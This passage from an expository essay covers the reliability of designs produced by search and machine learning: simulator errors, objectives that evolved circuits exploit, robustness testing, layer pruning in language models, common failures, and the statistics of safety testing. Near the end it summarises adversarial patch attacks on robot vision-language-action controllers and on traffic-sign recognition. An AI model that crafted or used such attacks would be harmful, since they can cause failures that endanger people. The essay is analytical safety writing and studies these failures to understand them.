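A search that relies on a learned simulator, as with the Princeton radio chips, tends to favour candidates whose scores the simulator overestimates. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal this because it doesn't focus on the candidates with the highest predicted scores.

The size of the effect can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose that the true quality of candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and the network's errors follow another with standard deviation σ, independently of quality. If the network rates a candidate d above average, its true advantage is on average only

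d × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose the true losses of candidate radio filters have a standard deviation of 0.4 decibels, and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. True differences then account for 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, of the variance in the ratings. The ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the best rating among 10,000 candidates will typically be about 3.85 standard deviations, or 1.9 decibels, better than average. The filter's real advantage will be about 0.64 of that, or 1.2 decibels. The engineers still get a good filter, but it is 0.7 decibels worse than its rating.

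The network's errors can be much larger for layouts unlike any in the training data. Suppose the errors for these layouts have a standard deviation of 1.2 decibels, while true quality varies as before. The network will then rate 5.7 per cent of the unfamiliar layouts at least 2 decibels better than average, compared with 0.003 per cent of the familiar ones. If the search tries equal numbers of both, unfamiliar layouts will outnumber familiar ones among these top candidates by about 1,800 to one. Yet an unfamiliar layout rated 2 decibels better than average is actually only 0.2 decibels better. An engineer who measured the network's accuracy only on familiar layouts would have no warning of this.

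Errors in fast models can be large, as they were in the first power estimates for the Frostbite processor. The corrected model agrees closely with a slower circuit simulation, but Frostbite hasn't been manufactured, so nobody can yet measure how far that simulation differs from a real chip. More reassuringly, the few Princeton chips that were manufactured worked.

Engineers who fully simulate the best candidates to catch overrated layouts can also add the results to the training data and search again. This helps much less with good layouts that the network underrates, because those rarely reach the final list, so engineers rarely simulate them.

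### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can be incomplete even if every measurement is accurate and takes place on the final hardware. Whitley and colleagues scored their evolved oscillator by counting pulses for one second and taking

1 / |f − n|

where f is the number of pulses they wanted and n is the number they counted. A circuit that was off by 4 pulses scored 0.25, and one that was off by 100 scored 0.01. The best circuit reached the top score. On an oscilloscope, though, its voltage stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and later counts missed the target by as much as 100 pulses per second. The formula rewards the right total in one particular second. It doesn't say that the pulses should be evenly spaced, which is most of what people want from an oscillator.

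The engineers needed a different formula, for example one that penalised uneven gaps between pulses. More varied test conditions would not have fixed the problem, because a circuit could give the right number of unevenly spaced pulses on every chip and at every temperature.

Layzell's score included a term for steady frequency, but radios still scored well because it also rewarded noise. He kept the noise reward because the search didn't work without it. Engineers may need to remove a reward after it has helped a search get started, or check the winning designs against the original requirement. Layzell could identify the radios immediately with an oscilloscope.

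In 2026, Verkor's engineers left the speed requirement out of their instructions to an AI agent and got slow processors. They could recognise the effect because they knew which requirement they had removed.

Pierre Marchal, a Swiss computer architecture researcher whom Davidson interviewed, thought incomplete objectives were easy to repair. If engineers find a problem, he said, they can add a constraint to the test and evolve a better solution. The evolved antenna supports his view, because when its requirements changed, the team had a new design within a month. But this method repairs only the problems that someone finds. That is acceptable for an oscillator on a laboratory bench, but for a brake it depends on who finds the problems and how.

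### Testing under varied conditions

Thompson's circuit tolerated the 10-degree range because the laboratory's temperature had varied while the circuit evolved. He proposed to vary the conditions deliberately by using about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could work in parallel, so the search would take no longer than with one.

Gordon and Bentley report that he tried it with five chips. He listed seven things that might vary: temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output, and the circuit's position on the chip. He then kept the five chips at the limits of these conditions and let the final population from the earlier experiment evolve further. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

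Thompson and Layzell followed this with an experiment on four chips at once. Two students at the University of São Paulo, Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, summarise it in a set of slides. Each circuit's score was its result on whichever chip it did worst:

F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

Ranking circuits by their minimum score can give a different winner from ranking them by their average. A circuit that scores 100, 100, 100 and 40 averages 85, which beats one that scores 82 on every chip, but its minimum of 40 loses to the other's 82. The team also made a clock available and let evolution decide which cells would use it. According to Silva and Floriano, the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and tolerated changes in temperature, though nobody could explain exactly how it worked.

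People who train robots in simulation use the same idea, often called domain randomisation. They vary the friction, masses and delays in the simulator so that a controller can't depend on one exact value. Gordon and Bentley describe an early version in which researchers ran a robot controller in as many simulated environments as possible.

Engineers can also divide the temperature range among several designs. Tech Briefs, a magazine about engineering developments, describes a simple logic gate that was evolved for 27 °C and gave increasingly wrong responses as the temperature rose to 180 °C. A second search produced a gate for 180 °C. The plan was to cover a wide range with a set of such circuits. That approach depends more on the thermometer and on whatever chooses between the circuits, and the search has improved neither.

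All these methods protect against the variations that somebody includes. Even known conditions can combine in many ways. If each of Thompson's seven conditions had two extremes, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and a design can be tested on five chips under at most five of them at a time. Slow changes are even harder to cover, because a test lasting a few seconds can't include ten years of ageing. A list of conditions written before Layzell's experiments would probably not have included unplugging a soldering iron. Letting the surroundings select the designs, as Chvykov suggests, would cover such events only if they happened during the search.

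### Adding noise

A design that depends on one exact dimension will do badly if the dimension is slightly wrong. Engineers can make a search avoid such designs by disturbing each candidate at random before scoring it. Let L(x) be a score to be minimised, where x is some dimension, and let the disturbances average zero with standard deviation s. Then the average score is approximately

L(x) + ½ s² L″(x)

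where L″ measures how sharply the score curves upwards around x. The noise therefore acts as a charge on designs whose performance falls away quickly.

For example, suppose one filter has a loss of 1.0 at its best width and a curvature of 200, while another has a loss of 1.2 and a curvature of 10. Without noise, the first is better. With a random error of 0.1 in the width, its average loss rises to 1.0 + ½ × 0.01 × 200 = 2.0, while the second filter's rises only to 1.25. The second is the better choice for a factory that can't control the width more closely than that.

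The size of the simulated noise has to match the real variation. If engineers apply too little, the search still selects the first filter, and many finished copies perform poorly. If they apply too much, the design gives up performance for tolerance it doesn't need. Adding noise to the width doesn't protect against errors in the thickness, and simulating independent errors doesn't protect against an error that affects every part of a chip in the same direction. Because optimizing under random noise favors good average performance, a design can still fail badly at one rare combination of errors.

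### Real hardware, and rules that limit the search

Testing every candidate on real hardware closes the gap between simulation and reality only for that piece of hardware. Thompson's and Layzell's circuits show that a design evolved this way can fail on another piece. In each generation, Adrian Stoica and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory scored some transistor circuits in simulation and others on a real chip. Gordon and Bentley explain that the aim was to favour designs that work in both. A circuit that depends on a physically impossible current fails on the chip, and one that depends on a particular chip's defects fails in the simulator. Circuits can still come to depend, without anyone noticing, on a condition that is the same in both, such as a constant room temperature.

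Hardware tests are also slow, and for many products they are too expensive to use throughout a search. Engineers can reconfigure an FPGA into a new circuit in seconds, but Bi's team would have had to manufacture a new photonic device for every step of its search.

For some products, engineers can accept the dependence and tune each copy separately. Gordon and Bentley describe mobile phone filters that an evolutionary algorithm adjusts after manufacture to correct for differences between their components. This let the maker use cheaper parts and discard fewer chips. But every phone contains a slightly different design, so a test of one filter is weaker evidence about the others. A filter may also need retuning as it ages.

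Engineers can forbid designs that cause trouble instead of adding tests. Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba evolved logic circuits in a simulator and banned feedback loops. Without loops, a circuit's final output doesn't depend on the exact speed of any gate, so a circuit that works in the simulator gives the same answers on any working chip of that type once its signals have settled. The researchers could use this one rule instead of testing on many chips because they understood why chips differ and which circuits those differences would affect.

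The rule would also have excluded the tone circuit, which is full of loops. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues accept that constraints make evolved circuits more robust, but object that they remove the possible advantages of unconventional designs. How much robustness matters depends on the job. A toy robot could use an unconventional circuit even if it stopped working on cold evenings, while a carmaker would probably accept a larger circuit to avoid having to find out what else the smaller one depends on.

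## Resistance to damage and to change

Supporters of search often describe the designs it produces as robust. Varied tests and added noise can make a design tolerate expected conditions, but supporters also make the broader claim that these designs can cope with unexpected problems, such as an overheated chip or a robot's broken leg. Some of the evidence comes from designs that keep working when damaged. In other experiments, the design fails and the machine searches for a replacement.

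### Searching again after a failure

Electronics on the surface of Venus would have to work above 460 °C, far hotter than ordinary silicon can stand. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) tried to extend the temperature range of circuits by redesigning them at high temperature. Their chip, built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had 64 cells, each with 14 transistors and 44 switches that set how the transistors connect. They evolved three circuits at room temperature, heated the chip with a jet of hot air until each circuit malfunctioned, and then ran the evolutionary algorithm again at the higher temperature.

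A rectifier recovered at 280 °C and an amplifier at 245 °C. The third circuit, a filter meant to pass a low tone and block a high one, recovered only partially.

| Filter | Low tone at the output (input = 1) | High tone at the output (input = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved and tested at 27 °C | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| The same circuit at 230 °C | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Evolved again at 230 °C | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The second search restored the low tone but let through more of the high tone than the failed circuit had. The switches stopped responding above 280 °C, so no arrangement of them could help. The processor that ran the algorithm stayed at room temperature throughout, which would be hard to achieve on Venus.

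Like Thompson's tone circuit, the original circuits were not robust to heat. The machine recovered because it still had a working search program, reconfigurable hardware and a correct signal to score new candidates against.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) made recovery faster by doing most of the search for gaits before the robot was damaged. Their six-legged robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers describe how it walks. A program simulated millions of gaits on an undamaged robot, sorted them by how long each leg spends on the ground, and kept the fastest of each kind. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

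If the robot slows down, it tries the most promising gait on the map and measures its speed. It then revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones, and tries again. For example, if several gaits that rely on the middle left leg turn out slow, it lowers its predictions for other gaits that use that leg. The robot stops when it has found a gait whose speed is at least 90 per cent of the highest it still predicts for any gait on the map.

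With one leg missing, the robot typically reached 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. With two legs missing, it reached 0.17, compared with 0.05. Across four kinds of damage, recovery took about a minute and eight trials. A direct search over the 36 numbers, without the map, found no working gait.

This is good evidence for search, because nobody had to list the kinds of damage in advance. The program built the map using an intact robot, and the map helped because it contained many different ways of walking, much as degeneracy helps an organism. But the comparison favored search, because the hand-designed gait was meant for six working legs, and an engineer could have prepared another for five.

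A follow-up paper, *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016), describes a damaged robot that learned while walking to a series of targets among obstacles. Without human help, it recovered most of its ability to move. Trial and error is riskier for a car with a burst brake hose, which may crash on the first bad trial, than for a slow walking robot, which can survive several.

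### Removing layers from neural networks

Some neural networks keep working after researchers delete whole layers, without any new search. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared two kinds of image classifier. In a conventional network called VGG, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. In a residual network, each block adds its result to its input,

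y = x + f(x)

where x is the input and f is the block's calculation. If someone deletes f, the block simply passes x along.

Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting a single block from a residual network with 54 blocks usually made no noticeable difference. A signal can go through each block or bypass it, so the residual network has 2⁵⁴ routes from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them. After ten deletions only one route in 1,024 remained, and the network still classified about 80 per cent of the pictures correctly.

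Training produced both networks, so the difference in tolerance can't come from search alone. People had designed the bypasses into one of them.

Large language models have bypasses too, and they can lose many layers and still do well on some tests. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, then retrained it on answers written by the intact model. The pruned model kept nearly 90 per cent of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4 per cent on tasks where it had to write out an answer, such as a program or a solution to a maths problem. When they retrained it on school maths problems, its score on similar problems rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, still below the intact model's 79.3 per cent.

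They also removed one layer at a time and asked the model to solve arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing certain layers near the middle made the model much worse at these, even though each answer was a single number. Removing some layers from other models made them lose track of brackets in computer code.

Damage to a model's long reasoning is easy to miss because its general knowledge can decline much less. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the model Qwen3-8B lost general knowledge only gradually as they removed layers. But after they removed two or three, giving it more time to think no longer improved its answers to hard problems. Another model, with one layer missing, correctly worked out that 17 divides a certain number, then kept repeating this. Retraining Qwen3-8B on 10,000 worked solutions helped but did not restore its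 ability to benefit from longer reasoning, and retraining the other model on 1,000 did not restore it either. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) tested single deletions and found a similar contrast. Removing one of the most important layers cut maths scores by 60 to 80 per cent, while the largest losses in factual recall were 10 to 30 per cent.

The location of the damage matters as well as the amount. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that one model kept 94 per cent of its maths score when it skipped eight non-adjacent layers, but only 40 per cent when the method allowed adjacent layers to be skipped. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes setting a few particular weights to zero in OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The model's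 perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose 3,663-fold. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect. An engineer who tested such a model by deleting weights at random would almost certainly miss the few that matter most.

Robot controllers built on language models also contain parts that seem unnecessary. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a controller whose action module normally takes information from 36 layers of a vision-language model. A version trained with only one of those connections succeeded at 45.6 per cent of simulated tasks, within 1.3 points of the full version. A version connected to a different single layer succeeded at 17.8 per cent.

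A part may look unnecessary because the test does not require it. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) reports that robot controllers recovered after losing many of their language layers and suggests the standard tasks may require little understanding of language.

### Robust to the hazards on the list

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle give a reason to expect this mixture of toughness and fragility. They argue that optimising a system against known hazards makes it robust to those hazards but extremely sensitive to unexpected ones and to design flaws, because optimisation puts the system's limited protection where the objective rewards it and leaves little elsewhere.

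Suppose a system faces two hazards, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Engineers have one unit of protection to divide between them, and a hazard with protection r causes a loss of 1/r. The expected loss is

0.99/r₁ + 0.01/r₂, with r₁ + r₂ = 1

At the best split, moving a little protection from one hazard to the other does not change the expected loss. This happens when 0.99/r₁² = 0.01/r₂², so each share is proportional to the square root of the hazard's probability. The square roots are 0.995 and 0.1, which gives r₁ = 0.909 and r₂ = 0.091.

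| Protection against each hazard | Expected loss | Expected loss if the probabilities swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.909 and 0.091 (optimal) | 1.2 | 10.9 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, Doyle and Carlson (2000) solve the general form of this problem, with any number of hazards. Their formula makes the loss zero under full protection, which lowers every figure in the table by 1 but doesn't change the best split. They warn that engineers who misjudge the probabilities may put protection in the wrong place, sometimes with disastrous results.

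The optimal split is less fragile than it looks from the last column. It beats the even split until the true probability of the second hazard passes about 9 per cent, nine times the estimate. A hazard missing from the list is a worse problem, because it gets no protection.

Carlson and Doyle also studied a simulated forest on a grid, where a spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. They used a simple search to plant trees one at a time, each where it added most to the expected number left after a fire. This produces dense patches separated by firebreaks, with small patches where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. On average, trees that survive the fire cover more than 90 per cent of the grid. But a single tree in a firebreak lets a fire cross, and if sparks start to land evenly, the large patches burn much more often.

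Human designers who optimise carefully face the same difficulty. Carlson and Doyle's examples include computer networks and power grids. The difficulty is harder to notice in designs found by search, because nobody has recorded which hazards each part is there to resist.

A different objective can reduce the danger. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) penalised large fires out of proportion to their size. In a forest of 128 by 128 cells, this eliminated the risk of losing the whole forest and reduced the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.900 or 0.888, depending on the strength of the penalty. They expected smaller patches to also help with faulty firebreaks and changes in the sparks, but did not test this. They noted that other systems might lose more performance.

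A search can sometimes produce designs that tolerate a kind of damage that never occurred during the search. In *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*, Miller and Hartmann evolved circuits for multiplying small numbers out of gates with random noise in their outputs. They then forced some gates to stay on permanently, which had not happened during the search. Large circuits evolved with noise lost accuracy more gradually than large circuits evolved without it. The researchers saw no clear benefit in small circuits and did not compare the evolved circuits with conventional ones.

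### When several ways of failing coincide

Structural engineers met a similar problem when they tried to make thin shells as light as possible. A thin upright tube with a load on top can fail by bowing sideways as a whole or by rippling in its wall. If the amount of metal is fixed, a wider tube has a thinner wall, so its resistance to bowing rises in proportion to R², where R is the radius, while its resistance to rippling falls in proportion to 1/R². The tube fails at whichever load is lower, so the strongest perfect tube would bow and ripple at the same load.

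A search that scores simulated tubes without imperfections will find this design. Whenever one kind of failure limits the score, the search improves resistance to it until another kind becomes equally limiting.

Real tubes are slightly bent. The load bends them further, which squeezes the wall harder on the inside of the bend. Let the load at which a perfect tube would bow be 1, and let a be the initial bend. In a simplified model, the wall ripples when the load P satisfies

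P × [1 + m/(1 − P)] = P_ripple, where m = 2a/R

and P_ripple is the load that would ripple the wall of a straight tube. In the optimised tube P_ripple is also 1, and the solution is roughly P = 1 − √m. The square root of a small number is comparatively large, so a bend of only half a per cent of the radius, which makes m 0.01, costs nearly 10 per cent of the strength. If the wall could take twice the load before rippling, the same bend would cost 1 per cent.

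Rippling also makes the wall less stiff, so the tube bends more, which causes more rippling. The collapse can therefore be sudden.

The table compares the optimised tube with one that uses the same metal but is about 5 per cent narrower and has a wall about 5 per cent thicker. The bend is 2 per cent of the optimised tube's radius.

| Condition of the tube | Strength of the optimised tube | Strength of the narrower tube |
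|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 91 |
| Slightly bent | 82 | 81 |
| Slightly bent, with dents that lower P_ripple by 30 per cent | 63 | 66 |

The optimised tube is clearly better in theory, but a slight bend removes almost all of its advantage, and dents make it the worse choice. Thin cylinders are especially sensitive to small flaws because many different ripple patterns appear at nearly the same load. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter explained in the 1940s how such flaws could greatly lower the load at which a cylinder buckles. In laboratory tests, some cylinders have collapsed at less than a third of the load calculated for a perfect cylinder, so engineers reduce the calculated load by a large factor.

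A search can allow for this if it scores tubes with realistic bends and dents, which engineers would have to measure on real tubes.

### Copies that fail together

Voting among several channels works less well if they fail together, which is a particular problem when the channels are copies of one learned controller. A broken wire can make one copy fail alone, but an input that the controller handles wrongly will cause the same error in every copy that receives it.

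Suppose each of three channels fails once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 0.001³, or one in a billion. But suppose 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three at once. The probability that all three fail from that cause is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

| Event | Independent failures | 5 per cent shared |
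|---|---|---|
| All three channels fail | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 20,000 |
| At least two fail, so the vote is wrong | 3 in a million | About 53 in a million |

The shared cause makes the loss of all three channels about 50,000 times more likely. Adding a fourth channel of the same kind would hardly help, because the same cause would disable it too.

One remedy is to have different people build each channel. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million randomly generated inputs.

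The programs were individually quite reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about one input in 1,400. But people working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult cases, so at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. On the worst inputs, eight programs failed together.

Several separately developed versions of a system can be more reliable than one, but engineers can't calculate the chance that all of them fail together by multiplying their failure rates, because the versions may fail on the same inputs. This also applies to neural networks, even if different companies train them. If none of their training pictures show a pedestrian carrying a mattress, all the networks may have trouble recognising one.

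### Inputs that someone has chosen

Neural networks can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise. Suppose part of a network adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. If each pixel randomly rises or falls by one unit, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 100. An attacker who knows the multipliers can choose which pixels to raise and which to lower so that every change pushes the total in the same direction, shifting it by 10,000 while still changing each pixel by only one unit.

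Researchers call such inputs adversarial. In 2025, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* reported attacks on the same kind of robot controller that had kept working after losing many language layers. The attackers put a small coloured patch in view of the robot's camera. In simulation, the patch reduced the success rate by up to 100 per cent on some tasks, and it also worked on a physical robot.

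Attacks on commercial products are less reliable. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, also from 2025, tested published attacks on sign-recognition systems in cars on the market. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of one system, but most succeeded much less often than earlier tests on research models had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they detect it, so hiding a sign requires preventing even a brief detection.

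An attack can also cause the shared failures that defeat voting. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including some trained on different pictures. Three different networks voting on an altered road sign may therefore all give the same wrong answer, and the error may recur in every car of a fleet that uses them.

### Protection and decay

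In *Robustness and complexity*, Steven Frank (2023) argues that when a system becomes better at correcting its parts' failures, those failures matter less, so selection for reliable parts weakens and the parts become less reliable. He calls this the paradox of robustness.

Suppose a part fails once in 1,000 uses, and engineers add a backup that catches 99 failures out of 100. The system now fails once in 100,000 uses. Switching to a cheaper part that fails ten times as often would add only nine system failures per 100,000 uses, compared with nine per 1,000 without the backup, so a search that weighs failures against cost may well accept the switch. If the search then accepts another tenfold increase in the part's failure rate, the part will fail once in ten uses and the system once in 1,000, as it did originally. Removing the backup at that point would make the system fail once in ten uses.

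Frank's clearest example comes from computer storage. Engineers once paid for very reliable disks because losing one could mean losing the data. Later they spread partly duplicated data across many disks and used a controller to rebuild whatever a failed disk held. They could then buy cheaper, less reliable disks.

He finds the logic compelling but admits that good biological examples are hard to find, because biologists would have to know when a protection first appeared and how the other parts changed afterwards. His argument doesn't imply that the whole system gets worse, since storage built from cheap disks can be both reliable and economical. Engineers can also replace the whole storage design if they need to, whereas organisms can't discard a protection so easily once their other parts depend on it.

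The same decay could affect the learned van controller described earlier if engineers always train it with the backup switched on. They could counter this by switching the backup off in some simulated runs and penalising the controller for every crash. From those runs they would also learn how often the controller fails without help, whereas a buyer of cheap disks can get the disks' failure rate from the maker.

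## What testing the whole can show

A disk maker measures how often its disks fail by running thousands of them and counting the failures, and its customers can use that figure without opening a disk. Supporters of search argue that people could judge learned controllers the same way, by their behavior.

### Trust without a list of parts

People already trust their safety to things that nobody specified part by part. Riders trusted horses long before anyone knew about nerve cells. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, how it reduces inflammation. Airlines test their pilots in simulators, and passengers trust those pilots without a specification of their brains.

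A system's behaviour is what injures or protects people, and a good explanation of how the system works inside can still lead to wrong predictions about that behaviour. Many drugs that should have worked according to the best theory of the disease have failed in trials. At the chemical reactor that Leveson describes, every part met its specification. A test of the whole plant that set off a minor alarm just after the catalyst was added would have exposed the fault.

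Trust in aspirin and pilots rests on more than test records. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, so trials of one batch apply to the next. An examiner watches a pilot for only a few hours, but knows from long experience how people's skills carry over to new situations and how people behave when tired. A learned controller that passed the same examination might fail in ways that no pilot would. Every vehicle in a fleet may also run the same controller, so one flaw could affect them all, whereas a pilot's mistake affects one aircraft.

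Medicine also shows that testing can miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74 per cent chance of including no cases. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians who want 95 per cent confidence rule out any p that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

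(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients has liver failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the drug causes it in fewer than one patient in 1,000. This is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower, or zero.

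Aircraft makers commonly work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To show by testing alone that a design meets this limit, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one machine.

Road deaths are more frequent, but still rare per mile driven. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

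Measuring the rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so testers need to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths to know the rate to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

| What the test should show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
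| Rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20 per cent lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles, but only two months to drive the 3.9 million. Road testing can therefore provide useful evidence about common kinds of harm long before it provides much evidence about deaths.

### Why repairs don't shorten the test enough

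Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight computer that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A computer that just met this target would run for an average of more than a million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be about 114 years.

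Programmers normally repair a program each time it fails. The rate of improvement can suggest how many repairs the program needs to reach a reliability target, but making them all could take far too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the flight computer's target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running.

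Testing exposes the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also warn that a repair can introduce a worse fault.

Both papers are about software that people wrote, so their arithmetic applies to specified designs as much as to designs found by search. A carmaker that specified every module of its braking software still could not demonstrate by testing a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. Supporters of specified parts need to show that their other evidence makes up for what testing cannot show.

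### What evidence about the parts adds

Littlewood and Strigini calculate how earlier knowledge and test results combine. In the simplest version of their formula, the probability that a system will run for another t hours without failing is

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours on test, and b is the number of such hours that the engineers' earlier knowledge is worth. If they know nothing beforehand, b is zero, and a system that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000. If b is a million, the same test moves the even-chance point only from 1,000,000 hours to 1,001,000. Almost all the confidence was there before the test began.

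The engineers then have to justify a b of a million. A good record with similar products helps less than one might expect. If a company's last eight systems all met their target, and nothing else is known about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 9/10 that the ninth will too. This figure also depends on the ninth system being similar to the others, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

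Testing parts separately can establish much lower failure rates than testing the whole system. Suppose three channels vote ten times a second, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million votes. Testers can establish that rate for a single channel with 3 million correct answers in a row, which takes about 83 hours. If the channels fail independently, the majority vote is wrong about three times in a trillion. Establishing that figure by testing the whole system would take more than 3,000 years.

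The saving depends entirely on the channels failing independently, and Butler and Finelli show how misleading an incomplete test of this can be. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing has about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

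Butler and Finelli accept the assumption that failures are independent for physical faults in computers with separate housings and power supplies, but not for design mistakes. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs had shown that such mistakes coincide. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if few components interact and their interactions are simple. Specified parts therefore give good evidence about physical failures, such as burst hoses and burnt-out chips, but much weaker evidence about mistaken requirements.

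Littlewood and Strigini later added another kind of argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They suggested that careful development and proof are best seen as evidence that a program might have no faults at all. An engineer can reasonably hope that a short program for opening a valve is perfect, but not that a network for recognising pedestrians is, because its makers already know that it makes mistakes.

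### Software updates and new roads

Test results apply only to the design tested. If a company retrains its cars' network every month, a hundred test cars drive about 1.8 million miles with each version. By the rule of three, a month without a death shows only that the version causes fewer than about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the rate for human drivers.

The company would say that each version is nearly the same as the last. Suppose its engineers are 99 per cent sure that an update is harmless, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it contains a new fault that kills someone every million miles. The update then adds an expected

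0.01 × 1/1,000,000

deaths per mile, or one per 100 million miles. This small doubt alone is worth nearly as many deaths as human drivers cause.

Three million further miles without a death would reduce the doubt from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000, so the company doesn't have to drive the whole 275 million miles again to rule out a fault that serious. A fault that killed someone every 50 million miles would be much harder to rule out. The 99 per cent is also hard to justify for a searched design, because retraining can change every weight in the network. An engineer who replaces one specified module can at least check that the others are unchanged.

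A safety record becomes weaker evidence when driving conditions change, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, but only 1 per cent of them in snow. Those 2.75 million miles show only that the fleet causes fewer than about 109 deaths per 100 million miles in snow. If the company then moves to a city where a fifth of driving is in snow, the record can't rule out 22 deaths per 100 million miles from snow alone, about 20 times the human rate. The cars may be safe in snow, but the total of 275 million miles doesn't show that they are.

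### Getting more out of each test

Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, calls RAND's figure of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. In Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, he assumes 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year. They would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and the first 275 million in about five months. Robotaxi companies have made driving on this scale more practical by running large fleets on public roads. But if the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, 96 people would die over the 8.8 billion miles. The measurement depends on counting those deaths, so the public would bear the risk while the evidence was collected.

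Even a large fleet of aircraft would retire before it had flown enough hours to confirm a failure rate of one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of a single such failure in 30 years. That implies about 100 million flying hours, a thirtieth of the 3 billion that the rule of three requires.

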